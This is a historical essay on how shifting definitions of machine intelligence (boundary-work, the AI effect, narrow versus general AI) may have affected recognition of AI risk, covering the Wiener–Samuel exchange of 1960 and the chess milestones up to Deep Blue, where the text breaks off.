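# How shifting definitions of real intelligence have shaped perceptions of AI risk

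## Boundary-work, narrow and general AI, and what would count as delay

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The field began in the mid-1950s, and although its members and critics have never agreed on what intelligence is, they have still drawn distinctions. The oldest is between machines that think and machines that merely calculate. A later one is between narrow AI, which does one job, and general AI, which could do most of what a human mind can do. People have redrawn both distinctions many times, usually after a new machine fell into a category where they thought it didn't belong.

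Over the same decades, a number of researchers warned that such machines could become dangerous. Some people replied that there was nothing to worry about yet, because the machines weren't really intelligent or were only narrow. Such replies may have made people recognise AI risks later than they otherwise would have. This is the delay claim, and it is hard to establish.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if a judge, exchanging typed messages with it and a hidden person, cannot reliably tell them apart. It became the best-known test of machine intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text), passed decisively in 2025 and that hardly anyone noticed. Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote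 the article, takes the muted reaction as a sign that people raise the standard for intelligence each time a machine meets it. That may be right, though many researchers had stopped thinking much of the test long before 2025. Béchard's account doesn't describe anyone dismissing a danger because the test had lost its standing, so it would take other evidence to show that the change made anyone less safe.

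### Gieryn's theory of boundary-work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn asked how people separate science from non-science in practice and what they gain by doing so. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that sets science apart. Karl Popper, for instance, proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. The proposals did not hold up well, because features thought to be unique to science kept turning up elsewhere or turned out not to be typical of science. Yet people still draw the line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics.

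Boundary-work refers to the arguments people use to distinguish one activity from another in order to gain or protect authority, resources or autonomy. Scientists do this by selecting certain characteristics of science, such as its methods or values, and presenting them to the public in a way that excludes some other activity from science. Gieryn developed the idea through three historical cases.

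John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted more public money and more teaching posts for scientists. The churches stood in his way because they had authority over education and over the explanation of natural events. Engineers and craftsmen were also an obstacle. They had built the steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons thought they had done so without help from science, which made it awkward to ask the public to pay for research. Tyndall changed his description of science to suit each opponent, in ways that were hard to reconcile. He called it empirical and useful when arguing against the churches, but theoretical and pure when arguing against the engineers, comparing its value to that of Homer's *Iliad*.

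In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The public regarded their leading local advocate, George Combe, as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies attacked that reputation, saying that phrenology was too vague to test and that phrenologists meddled in religion and appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted Combe's claims about the cerebellum, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Edinburgh University still refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section for phrenology.

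Gieryn's most recent case was a year old when he published. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using openly published American science to build up its military, and in August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that university research produces basic knowledge rather than recipes for hardware, that very little of the leak to the Soviet Union came through it, and that the government should therefore not restrict it. The panel also told legislators that American technological leadership rests on this research. Gieryn points out that the panel sharply separated basic from applied science when arguing against controls, but blurred the distinction when justifying funding.

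Tyndall used boundary-work to expand scientists' authority into territory that other people held, the anatomists used it to expel rivals who also claimed to be scientists, and the Academy's panel used it to protect researchers' autonomy by blaming bad consequences on people outside science. Gieryn explicitly declines to accuse them of dishonesty. Science really is both pure and applied, so Tyndall could choose whichever true description served the occasion. Tensions within science make different descriptions available, and scientists choose the one that suits their interests. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) extended the approach to cold fusion and organic farming and still found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science.

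### Two boundaries in AI

The field of AI has a boundary between machine and mind. It also has one between respectable and disreputable research, which limits what a serious computer scientist can work on or worry about without losing standing.

The theory fits the research boundary well. Gieryn expected to find the same rhetoric in quarrels between disciplines and specialties, and the sociologist Steve Hoffman (2015), in *Thinking science with thinking machines*, found something very similar in AI. Hoffman observed two AI laboratories in one department of an American university from 2004 to 2007. One lab built programs that reason by analogy and relied mostly on federal grants, several of them from military agencies. The other built tools for finding and processing information and kept close ties with companies and investors. Each lab defined "real AI" in a way that excluded the other's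 work. Even the name of the field may be a product of boundary-work. Bender (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term from its first use in a 1955 grant proposal, whose writers wanted to please a funder and distance themselves from cybernetics, the neighbouring work of Norbert Wiener and colleagues.

Gieryn's concept of boundary-work is harder to apply to the boundary between machine and mind. He studied groups of people competing for the same money and respect, and a checkers program competes for neither. Only the people who talk about the program have anything to gain or lose. A researcher may want the public to count it as intelligent, while a critic may want to exclude it. CASTAC's *How (Not) to Talk about AI*, a post on a blog for anthropologists of technology, describes complaints from both sides. The writer Ian Bogost objected that firms call ordinary software "AI" to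 please investors, while AI researchers objected that critics changed the standard for intelligence whenever a program worked.

Another difference matters more for questions of risk. Tyndall could make science "pure" for an evening by describing it that way, but denying that a program thinks doesn't make it less capable. Anyone can test whether a machine can do a particular thing, and the result doesn't depend on what people call the machine.

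### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In her classic 1979 description, the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Primož Krašovec quotes this line in *The AI effect today* (2025) and argues that people say a task requires no real intelligence only after a machine has done it.

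The shortest version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter reported it in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later corrected the wording in *CV*, an online list of sayings and coinages, to "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The two sentences describe different things. Tesler's is about the mind, the idea being that people who think intelligence makes humans special will deny it to any machine or animal that seems to have it too. Hofstadter's is about the name of a research field. In *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2024) dates more than a dozen similar sayings from 1971 onwards, and nearly all of those from the 1980s are about the name. O'Toole's example is software for symbolic algebra, which began as AI and became a branch of algorithm design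 once it worked well. That change did not require anyone to rethink intelligence, and it is hard to see what danger the relabelling could have hidden.

Many of the people on O'Toole's list worked in AI, so the complaint wasn't a neutral one. To say that critics always move the goalposts is to treat their doubts as a bias, which is useful if the doubts are about your own research programme. And some critics had set up their goalposts in advance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human action does not reduce to following rules, and that AI programs would therefore fail once they left their simplified toy worlds, as CASTAC recounts. That is a prediction, and one that a program could have refuted. It doesn't fit Krašovec's "always". (Psychologists have since looked for the effect in experiments.)

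The opposite error, the ELIZA effect, is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling that it doesn't have. It is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which held typed conversations, most famously in the manner of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program scans each sentence for keywords. If it finds "you" and later "me", it puts the words between them into a stock phrase, so that "It seems that you hate me" produces "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. The program has no information about hatred or anything else, but users assumed it understood them because a therapist who says "Tell me about boats" doesn't seem ignorant of boats.

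Weizenbaum also described the AI effect, five years before the earliest saying on O'Toole's list, and approved of it. Once a program is explained in plain language, Weizenbaum wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it "from the shelf marked 'intelligent' to that reserved for curios". Weizenbaum wrote the paper to bring about this demotion for his own program, adding that "few programs ever needed it more". So in at least one famous case, people were right to stop calling a machine intelligent.

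Krašovec treats the two effects as ends of one scale, since both measure a machine against the human mind as people experience it from the inside. People can't help tying intelligence to self-awareness. They happily pretend that a puppet or a simple chatbot has a mind because they know it doesn't, but a capable machine threatens that pretence, and the easy response is to deny its intelligence. On this account, the ELIZA effect was common while machines were weak and gave way to the AI effect as they grew stronger. The psychology is plausible, but the history is less convincing, because McCorduck's critics were already dismissing checkers programs, which were weak by any later standard.

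### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is a system for one task or a small family of tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds a practical sign of narrowness, which is that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system after a slight change in context or task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term from 1997, is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks.

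There is no agreed test for AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects widely differing definitions. One requires flexible intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Another requires outperforming the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. A machine could meet the looser definition years before it met the stricter one, and in the meantime two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term "a constantly moving goalpost" and proposes to fix its meaning with a score from 0% to 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that policymakers find it hard to design effective rules without solid measurement.

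A machine's breadth is separate from its level of ability, and part of the confusion comes from treating "narrow" and "general" as low and high points on a single scale. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but can do almost nothing else. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could attempt a translation, a summary, a short story or a quiz question, but was poor at most of them. Which is closer to real intelligence depends on whether breadth or level of ability counts, and people have given different answers at different times.

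In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Levels of AGI, a scale that includes the distinction between narrow and general AI. Its higher levels run from "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults) through "Expert" (the 90th) and "Virtuoso" (the 99th) to "Superhuman" (better than all humans), and each can apply to a narrow or a general system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues class AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth also comes in degrees, and replace the choice between narrow and general with five steps.

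The scale rates systems by their performance, regardless of the process behind it. By that rule a calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. But *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adapts the scale, lists calculator software at the lowest level, "No AI". That placement may be sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which machines count as AI rather than on performance. It shows how easily the old distinction between thinking and calculating can return to a framework that was meant to replace it with measurement.

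### What would count as delay

Even if boundary-work theory fits AI perfectly, it cannot settle the delay claim, because it describes how people draw boundaries, not whether they are right. The Edinburgh anatomists had selfish reasons to exclude the phrenologists, but phrenology was still wrong. The Academy's panel is the closest parallel among the old cases, since it used a boundary to play down a risk to national security. Gieryn left open whether the panel's advice was good for national security, calling that "a matter for the public and its legislators to debate".

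Nor does a stricter definition of intelligence have to make anyone feel safer. A person can think a program stupid and dangerous at the same time. The definition only bears on risk if somebody connects the two. An episode therefore supports the delay claim only if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody moved a boundary, or invoked an existing one.
2. Somebody gave that boundary as a reason to discount a risk that others had stated.
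3. The risk later materialised, or people who had doubted it came to accept it.
4. Recognition would have come sooner without the move.

The Turing test story meets only the first condition, as do most anecdotes about moving goalposts, so a long list of them proves little. To show that a boundary served as a reason, one needs a text in which someone says, more or less, that the risk can wait because the machine is only narrow or doesn't really think. For the condition about outcomes, later acceptance that a risk is real is weaker evidence than an accident, because people sometimes come to believe in risks that don't exist.

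The counterfactual is the hardest part, because nobody can observe how the same history would have gone with a different definition of intelligence, but indirect evidence is possible. If people who rejected the boundary took the risk seriously years earlier, on the same facts, that is evidence that the boundary caused delay. So is a policy change that comes soon after a change of definition rather than after a new accident or discovery. If people who never used the boundary were just as slow, it probably didn't cause the others' delay.

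Four other explanations could account for the same episodes. One is that the doubters were right to be sceptical, given the evidence they had. Anyone who said in 1966 that ELIZA understood nothing was right, and later language models don't change that.

Commercial interest is harder to separate from the effect of a definition, because boundary-work already involves interests. A company may tell regulators that its product is "just a tool." If it would have fought the regulation anyway, using another argument, then its commercial interest, rather than the definition, caused the delay. The case that the definition mattered is stronger when people with no commercial stake found it convincing.

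Researchers can misjudge when general AI will arrive without drawing any boundary around real intelligence. A researcher can agree that general AI would be dangerous, expect it in a hundred years, and be wrong by seventy years. A better definition of intelligence would not have corrected that forecast.

Finally, there is weariness with hype. In the early 1980s, companies and universities had great hopes for expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as elaborate decision trees. By the end of the decade, the technology had largely fallen out of favour with both, as Hoffman recounts. People who had lived through that had good reason to discount the next large claim about AI, including the claim that it was dangerous. They differ from people relying on a boundary in that they tend to cite the broken promises rather than what the machine is.

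## Learning machines in 1960: Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave a lecture in Chicago on how his early predictions about automatic machines had turned out. *Science* published a version of it, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, on 6 May 1960. On 16 September the journal published a reply by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, who called it a refutation. Samuel had written the checkers program that Wiener used as his main evidence that machines could escape their makers' control.

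Wiener began with an attitude he attributed to "the man in the street", that machines cannot be original. People usually said that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. They inferred that a machine must always remain subject to its maker, who can change its course at any time. On that basis, Wiener wrote, many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" and contradicted the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener didn't name these people, but four months later Arthur Samuel made much the same argument in print.

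### A program that beat its author

No computer of the time could play checkers by working through every possibility. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, put the number of possible choices in a game at 10^40. Samuel's program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent would pick the one with the lowest. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces a player had and how freely they could move.

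*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes two ways the program learned. One was rote learning, in which the program stored positions along with the scores it had calculated for them. When a stored position came up again, its score already reflected several moves of looking ahead, so the program could look further ahead with the same amount of computation. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played like a better-than-average novice. It also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction, because a program that values a win in three moves and a win in nine equally may put off winning indefinitely. Samuel had it reduce a score slightly for each move of delay, so that it chose quick wins and slow defeats.

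The other way was to change the weights. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener imagines a program that weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4, but could have used 10:3:2. Suppose one position rates 4, 1 and 1 on these features and another rates 3, 2 and 3. The 9:4:4 weights give totals of 44 and 47, so the program chooses the second position. The 10:3:2 weights give 45 and 42, so it chooses the first. Changing the weights can therefore change the program's play without anyone specifying a different move.

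To find good weights, Samuel had two copies of the program play each other. One adjusted its weights after each move, while the other kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If the adjusting copy won, the other adopted its weights. Otherwise, the program made an arbitrary change to the adjusting copy's weights, and the copies played again.

After 8 or 10 hours of playing time, a computer could play better than the person who had written the program. (Wiener's figure was 10 to 20 hours.) Samuel had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The paper's abstract describes the correct signs and weights of those features as "unknown and unspecified", which means Samuel hadn't even told the program whether a given feature was good or bad for the player who had it.

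The program was still not a great player. Good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and Samuel's second paper on it, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that it still could not outplay masters. Many people overestimated it. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work gave the false impression that checkers was a solved game, and researchers largely ignored it for more than 25 years.

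### Danger without superior intelligence

Wiener concluded that learning programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This was a stretch, because losing a board game to a program is not the same as losing control of it. Samuel could have switched the computer off between moves. The rest of Wiener's article is more convincing because it depends much less on checkers.

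Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but he warned that if a machine acts much faster than they can follow, they may only work out what it is doing after it has finished. An off switch doesn't solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because the brain receives no information about the position of the limbs. He also gave the example of a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

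The factory also illustrates Wiener's other worry, that a machine will pursue the goal people gave it and not the one they had in mind. His most serious example was nuclear war. A machine could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival. Wiener therefore advised people to check that the goal they gave a machine was "the purpose which we really desire". He had little evidence that any government was planning to use learning machines this way. In the article, he wrote only that machines that don't learn were "probably already in use" in this field, and in *God and Golem, Inc.*, only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption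 that the United States and Russia were considering learning machines.

Wiener's warning does not require a machine to be cleverer than people, and the bottle factory hardly needs to be intelligent at all. He thought the brain was far better than any machine at the higher levels of logic, and expected it to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least". But a machine can outperform people at a task without being more intelligent than they are, and that is enough for a disaster if they have set it the wrong task.

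One of Wiener's arguments, unlike the one about the bottle factory, does depend on intelligence, and this difference matters for judging Samuel's reply. Wiener wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He warned that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines operated at a higher psychological level.

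### Samuel's answer, and what it left standing

Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will and, unless it malfunctions, produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. To think otherwise, he wrote, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

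This is a reasonable answer to Butler. A checkers program doesn't resent its maker, and it was sensible to tell the public so. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will of its own either. Its owner put in "maximum productivity", got it, and would go bankrupt even if Samuel's central claim were entirely true. If machines return only what people put in, people who put in the wrong purpose will get it back, which is what Wiener was warning about. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" make the problem easier to see, since making another million bottles is a subsidiary intention of maximising output.

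The claim is also ambiguous. Samuel put in the procedure for finding the weights, but not the weights themselves. Wiener made this point in *God and Golem, Inc.* He agreed that the designer had "in one sense" built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but wrote that this didn't mean the designer had foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating his program, yet for a considerable period it beat him fairly consistently. Wiener conceded that Samuel was no expert to begin with and later learned to win, but Burck reported in October 1964 that the program "now consistently beats him". Wiener and Burck may have meant different versions of the program.

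Alan Turing had dealt with the same objection ten years earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He traced it to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that she had described the evidence available to her, which did not show what later machines could do. He added, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." People who doubt this, he suggested, assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, but working out the consequences takes time. In his argument about speed, Wiener started from the same observation and asked what a machine might do in the meantime.

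Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including "learn from experience" and "do something really new". He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. Samuel's program learned from experience within the decade. Whether it also did something really new depends on what counts as new, which Samuel and Wiener disagreed about.

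Another objection on Turing's list, which he called "heads in the sand," bears more directly on risk. The objection is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they can't. Turing wrote that few people put it so openly, but that it affected most who thought about the question, especially intellectuals, because they valued thinking most. He offered no evidence for this. If he was right, some people say machines can't think because the possibility frightens them, which reverses the usual account that people feel safe because they believe machines can't think.

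According to Burck's *Fortune* article, Samuel said the program used no technique unknown to people. He said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative" analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this as proof that the machine wasn't superior, but Wiener had warned about just such a machine, one that was unimaginative and far too fast for people to follow.

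Samuel admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He put the chance of building one at about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added other people's estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. But at those prices, Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give about $10.5 billion. Samuel's estimate of the odds was a forecast about engineering, so a different definition of intelligence would not have changed it.

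Two decades later, Samuel (1981) returned to Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener about the automatic factory. In the comments, which survive in a computer file dated March 1981, Samuel called the Wiener of 1952 complacent. Wiener had then seen no great harm in computers, partly, Samuel thought, because he believed they would always be severely limited compared with the brain. In the passage Samuel quotes, Wiener puts the machine "at a much lower level of organization and complexity" and says that its dangers are not those of an independent will.

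This looks like good evidence for the delay claim, since it shows Wiener using a low opinion of machines to play down their dangers eight years before his 1960 warning. But in the same sentence he goes on to say that the real danger was a machine embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to the bottle factory example. He had also published a book on the ethical and social implications of cybernetics in 1950, so "complacent" may be too strong. And he still ranked the brain above the machine in 1960, when he was worried; the change since 1952 was that machines had begun to learn.

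Samuel judged the later Wiener more harshly. He wrote of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In the same comments he criticised the earlier Wiener for underestimating what computers would be able to do. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He denied that machines had a will of their own, but he was happy to let them do a great deal of work that seemed to need intelligence.

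### Giant brains and IBM's image

Samuel was writing after a decade of excited publicity about computers. The insurance executive Edmund Berkeley had published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* in 1949, and he set a very low bar for a brain. As Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* recounts, he counted a machine as one if it could handle information, move it from one part to another and control the order of its operations flexibly. Readers could build their own thinking machine, Simon, from relays, two light bulbs and two homemade paper-tape readers.

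The founders of AI reserved the word "thinking" for tasks that were hard to program, such as proving theorems or using language, and excluded tasks like calculating payrolls and solving numerical equations. Communications of the ACM describes this as a retreat from the idea that every digital computer was already thinking. AI researchers later complained when others raised the standard for machine intelligence, but their own field had begun by raising it. There is no sign that this early change made anyone less worried about computers.

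Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, described the reaction to this publicity in his early 1960s essay *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*. He observed that exaggerated claims about giant brains had provoked exaggerated denials. The people who built computers were among the quickest to insist that their machines didn't think, and critics kept raising the minimum standard for intelligence so that whatever a machine had just done fell short of it. Armer preferred to treat intelligence as a continuum that could include machines, even if they ranked low.

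Armer's essay is good evidence that people moved the boundary of what counted as intelligence, some of them out of irritation with hype. But Armer was trying to improve the climate for AI research, and he complained mainly that denials of machine intelligence were unfair to the machines, so his essay doesn't show that those denials hid a danger.

IBM had a commercial reason to play down machine intelligence. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, told the historian William Aspray in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989) that IBM made a promising start in AI and then carried out a "purge" in 1959. He said there was "allegedly some PR aspect", because machines as smart as people were bad for the company's image. IBM was trying to sell computers to businesses and wanted them to look familiar and unthreatening. McCarthy also blamed a philosopher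 at the company who thought AI could never work. This is hearsay thirty years after the event, and McCarthy told Aspray to ask Samuel, among others, what had really happened. McCarthy's claim that "everything was wiped out" can't be quite right, since Samuel was still publishing on AI as an IBM employee in 1962.

The Four Hundred, a trade newsletter, gave a more dramatic version in 2014. In its account, orders for the IBM 701 computer dried up when customers began to fear for their jobs, IBM then suspended AI research, and its salesmen reassured clients that "computers can only do what we program them to do." The newsletter gives no source, and the story is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's date. IBM had been selling the 701's successor, the 704, since 1955, so a slump in 701 orders is an unlikely reason to stop AI research in 1959.

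The salesmen's alleged line resembles Samuel's argument in *Science*, but nothing shows that IBM asked him to make it, and he was still making the same judgement in 1981, long after he had left the company for Stanford. His case looks more like Tyndall's. Samuel told other engineers that his program had learned to play better than he did, while he stressed to the wider readership of *Science* that it returned only what someone had put in. Both descriptions were accurate and suited their audiences.

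### Whether the reply caused delay

Samuel's reply meets the first two conditions for delay. He distinguished machines from minds, and he gave that distinction as a reason to discount a danger Wiener had stated in print.

The condition about outcomes is harder to judge. No learning machine has started a nuclear war, and Samuel had a fair case in 1981 that computers had done much more good than harm. But Wiener's argument about badly stated goals has lasted. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes a "strong overlap" between his article and the forum's arguments about AI risk. People there were already inclined to worry, so their later acceptance of his argument is weaker evidence than a change of mind among the doubters would be.

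There is less evidence that people would have recognised the risk sooner without the boundary. Burck's article allows a rough comparison, because two of the researchers it covers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, rejected the boundary outright. They held that people are no less determinate than computers and that a program would one day do practically everything a human brain can do. If the boundary kept people calm, Newell and Simon should have been among the most alarmed. Burck reports only their enthusiasm, though a magazine article is weak evidence of what they privately feared.

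The psychologist Ulric Neisser accepted a version of the boundary between human and machine thinking, and it made him more worried about computers. If machines thought as people do, he told Burck, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But he considered computers "shallowly motivated". He said this didn't matter in technical work but would matter a great deal if people used computers to make military or political decisions.

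Burck also had reasons for calm that did not depend on denying that computers think. Two researchers, David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, had recently warned in *Science* that military computers might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge. Burck agreed they had a point but called their case one-sided because they relied on supposition instead of experience. He added that experts were already studying the problem and that any business that left its judgement to computers would lose out to smarter competitors.

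In February 1964, an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers think. He replied in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that they can certainly learn, and that whether to call that thinking is "a terminological matter". He agreed with Samuel that machines would not rise up by themselves. He said it would be suicide, not assassination, if people handed their decisions over to machines out of laziness or cowardice and were harmed as a result.

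It is also unclear what Samuel's reply could have delayed. Wiener ended his article by urging people to use their full imagination about where new techniques might lead. In the 1964 interview he was a little more specific, saying that the military needed systems to show what would happen if someone pushed the button, and when not to push it. He did not suggest on either occasion a measurable point at which a builder should stop or add safeguards, as AI companies now try to do with capability thresholds.

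## Chess and Go: tests of intelligence that were dropped once machines passed them

Samuel had taught a computer to play checkers, but chess was considered a deeper game, and for decades many researchers treated playing it well as a sign of general thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people responded that chess had never been a good test. They often suggested Go as a replacement, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016.

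The people who dropped chess as a test of intelligence had a good argument, even though doing so looks like a textbook case of the AI effect. A machine had just mastered the game without being able to do anything else. It's also hard to name a danger that anyone overlooked as a result. Chess is therefore a useful control for the claim that such shifts cause harmful delay. If we read the evidence in a way that leads us to find harmful delay here, we would probably find it anywhere.

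### Why chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon observed that people generally believed skilful chess required thinking. He predicted that a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

A typical chess game allows about 10^120 variations, far too many to work through, so Shannon proposed looking ahead and scoring positions, as Samuel later did in checkers. Shannon's illustrative formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracted the opponent's total. A player who is a knight up and two pawns down, with ten fewer legal moves, is rated level with the opponent.

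Shannon divided chess programs into type A, which searched every line of play to a fixed depth, and type B, which followed only the promising lines. As Ensmenger (2011) recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Shannon preferred type B because it was closer to how people play, and he expected type A programs to be slow and weak. That expectation made chess look like a good test of intelligence, because if exhaustive search couldn't produce good chess, a program that played well would need something like judgement.

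Herbert Simon called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. But Ensmenger points out that in a 1958 paper with Clifford Shaw, Simon and Allen Newell said the program had to make good moves for the right reasons and that its value lay in simulating human thought. So the people who complained in 1997 that Deep Blue didn't play as humans do were applying a condition set decades before it won.

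Chess also appealed to researchers for practical reasons that have little to do with whether it measures intelligence. It had centuries of recorded games, a rating system and tournaments, so researchers could show steady progress to their funders.

Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and if you asked it for a game it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

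### Dreyfus loses to a computer

In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, compared this prediction with how chess programs had actually performed. In October 1960, Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus wrote that five years later, no program could play even amateur chess.

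Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and sudden difficulty in machine translation and problem solving. He attributed it to human abilities that digital computers lacked. One was "fringe consciousness", the background awareness that draws a player's attention to an interesting part of the board before the player starts counting moves. He argued that progress in the harder areas of AI would have to wait for computers of "an entirely different sort".

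Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), pointing out that MacHack, a program written at MIT, had beaten Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press. AI researchers had arranged the match. Ensmenger considers the result irrelevant to Dreyfus's larger critique, since Dreyfus had never claimed to be a strong player. That's fair, but the result did show that Dreyfus had misjudged how soon programs would play respectable amateur chess.

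Papert's argument against Dreyfus was stronger than the match result. He argued that Dreyfus kept asking whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well they could play and with how much computing power. A task beyond the machines of the 1950s might be possible for a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity. Computers mastered chess in almost exactly this way. Simon's deadline was thirty years too early, though, so Dreyfus was right to distrust it.

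Papert also made an early version of the delay claim. He sympathised with people who feared what computers would do to society, and wrote that "the steady encroachment of the computer must be faced." He thought it cowardly to respond by hiring philosophers to promise that machines could never enter "uniquely human" territory. This is a weak charge against Dreyfus, because he was attacking exaggerated claims about programs, not warnings about them.

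### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue was essentially a type A program on a very large scale. It ran on 30 processors with 480 specialised chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in three minutes, the time allowed for a move. Its engineers wrote the scoring function by hand, using ideas from chess books and adding terms to cover known weaknesses of computers. Grandmasters helped them find further flaws. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by two games to one, with three draws.

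Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order in the deciding game and resigned after 19 moves. He had been shaken by the second game, in which Deep Blue passed up a devastating queen move for a quiet pawn move that looked like human subtlety. According to Saletan (1997), who collected twenty reactions to the match for Slate, a printout showed that the computer had simply looked ahead and found that the pawn move led to better positions.

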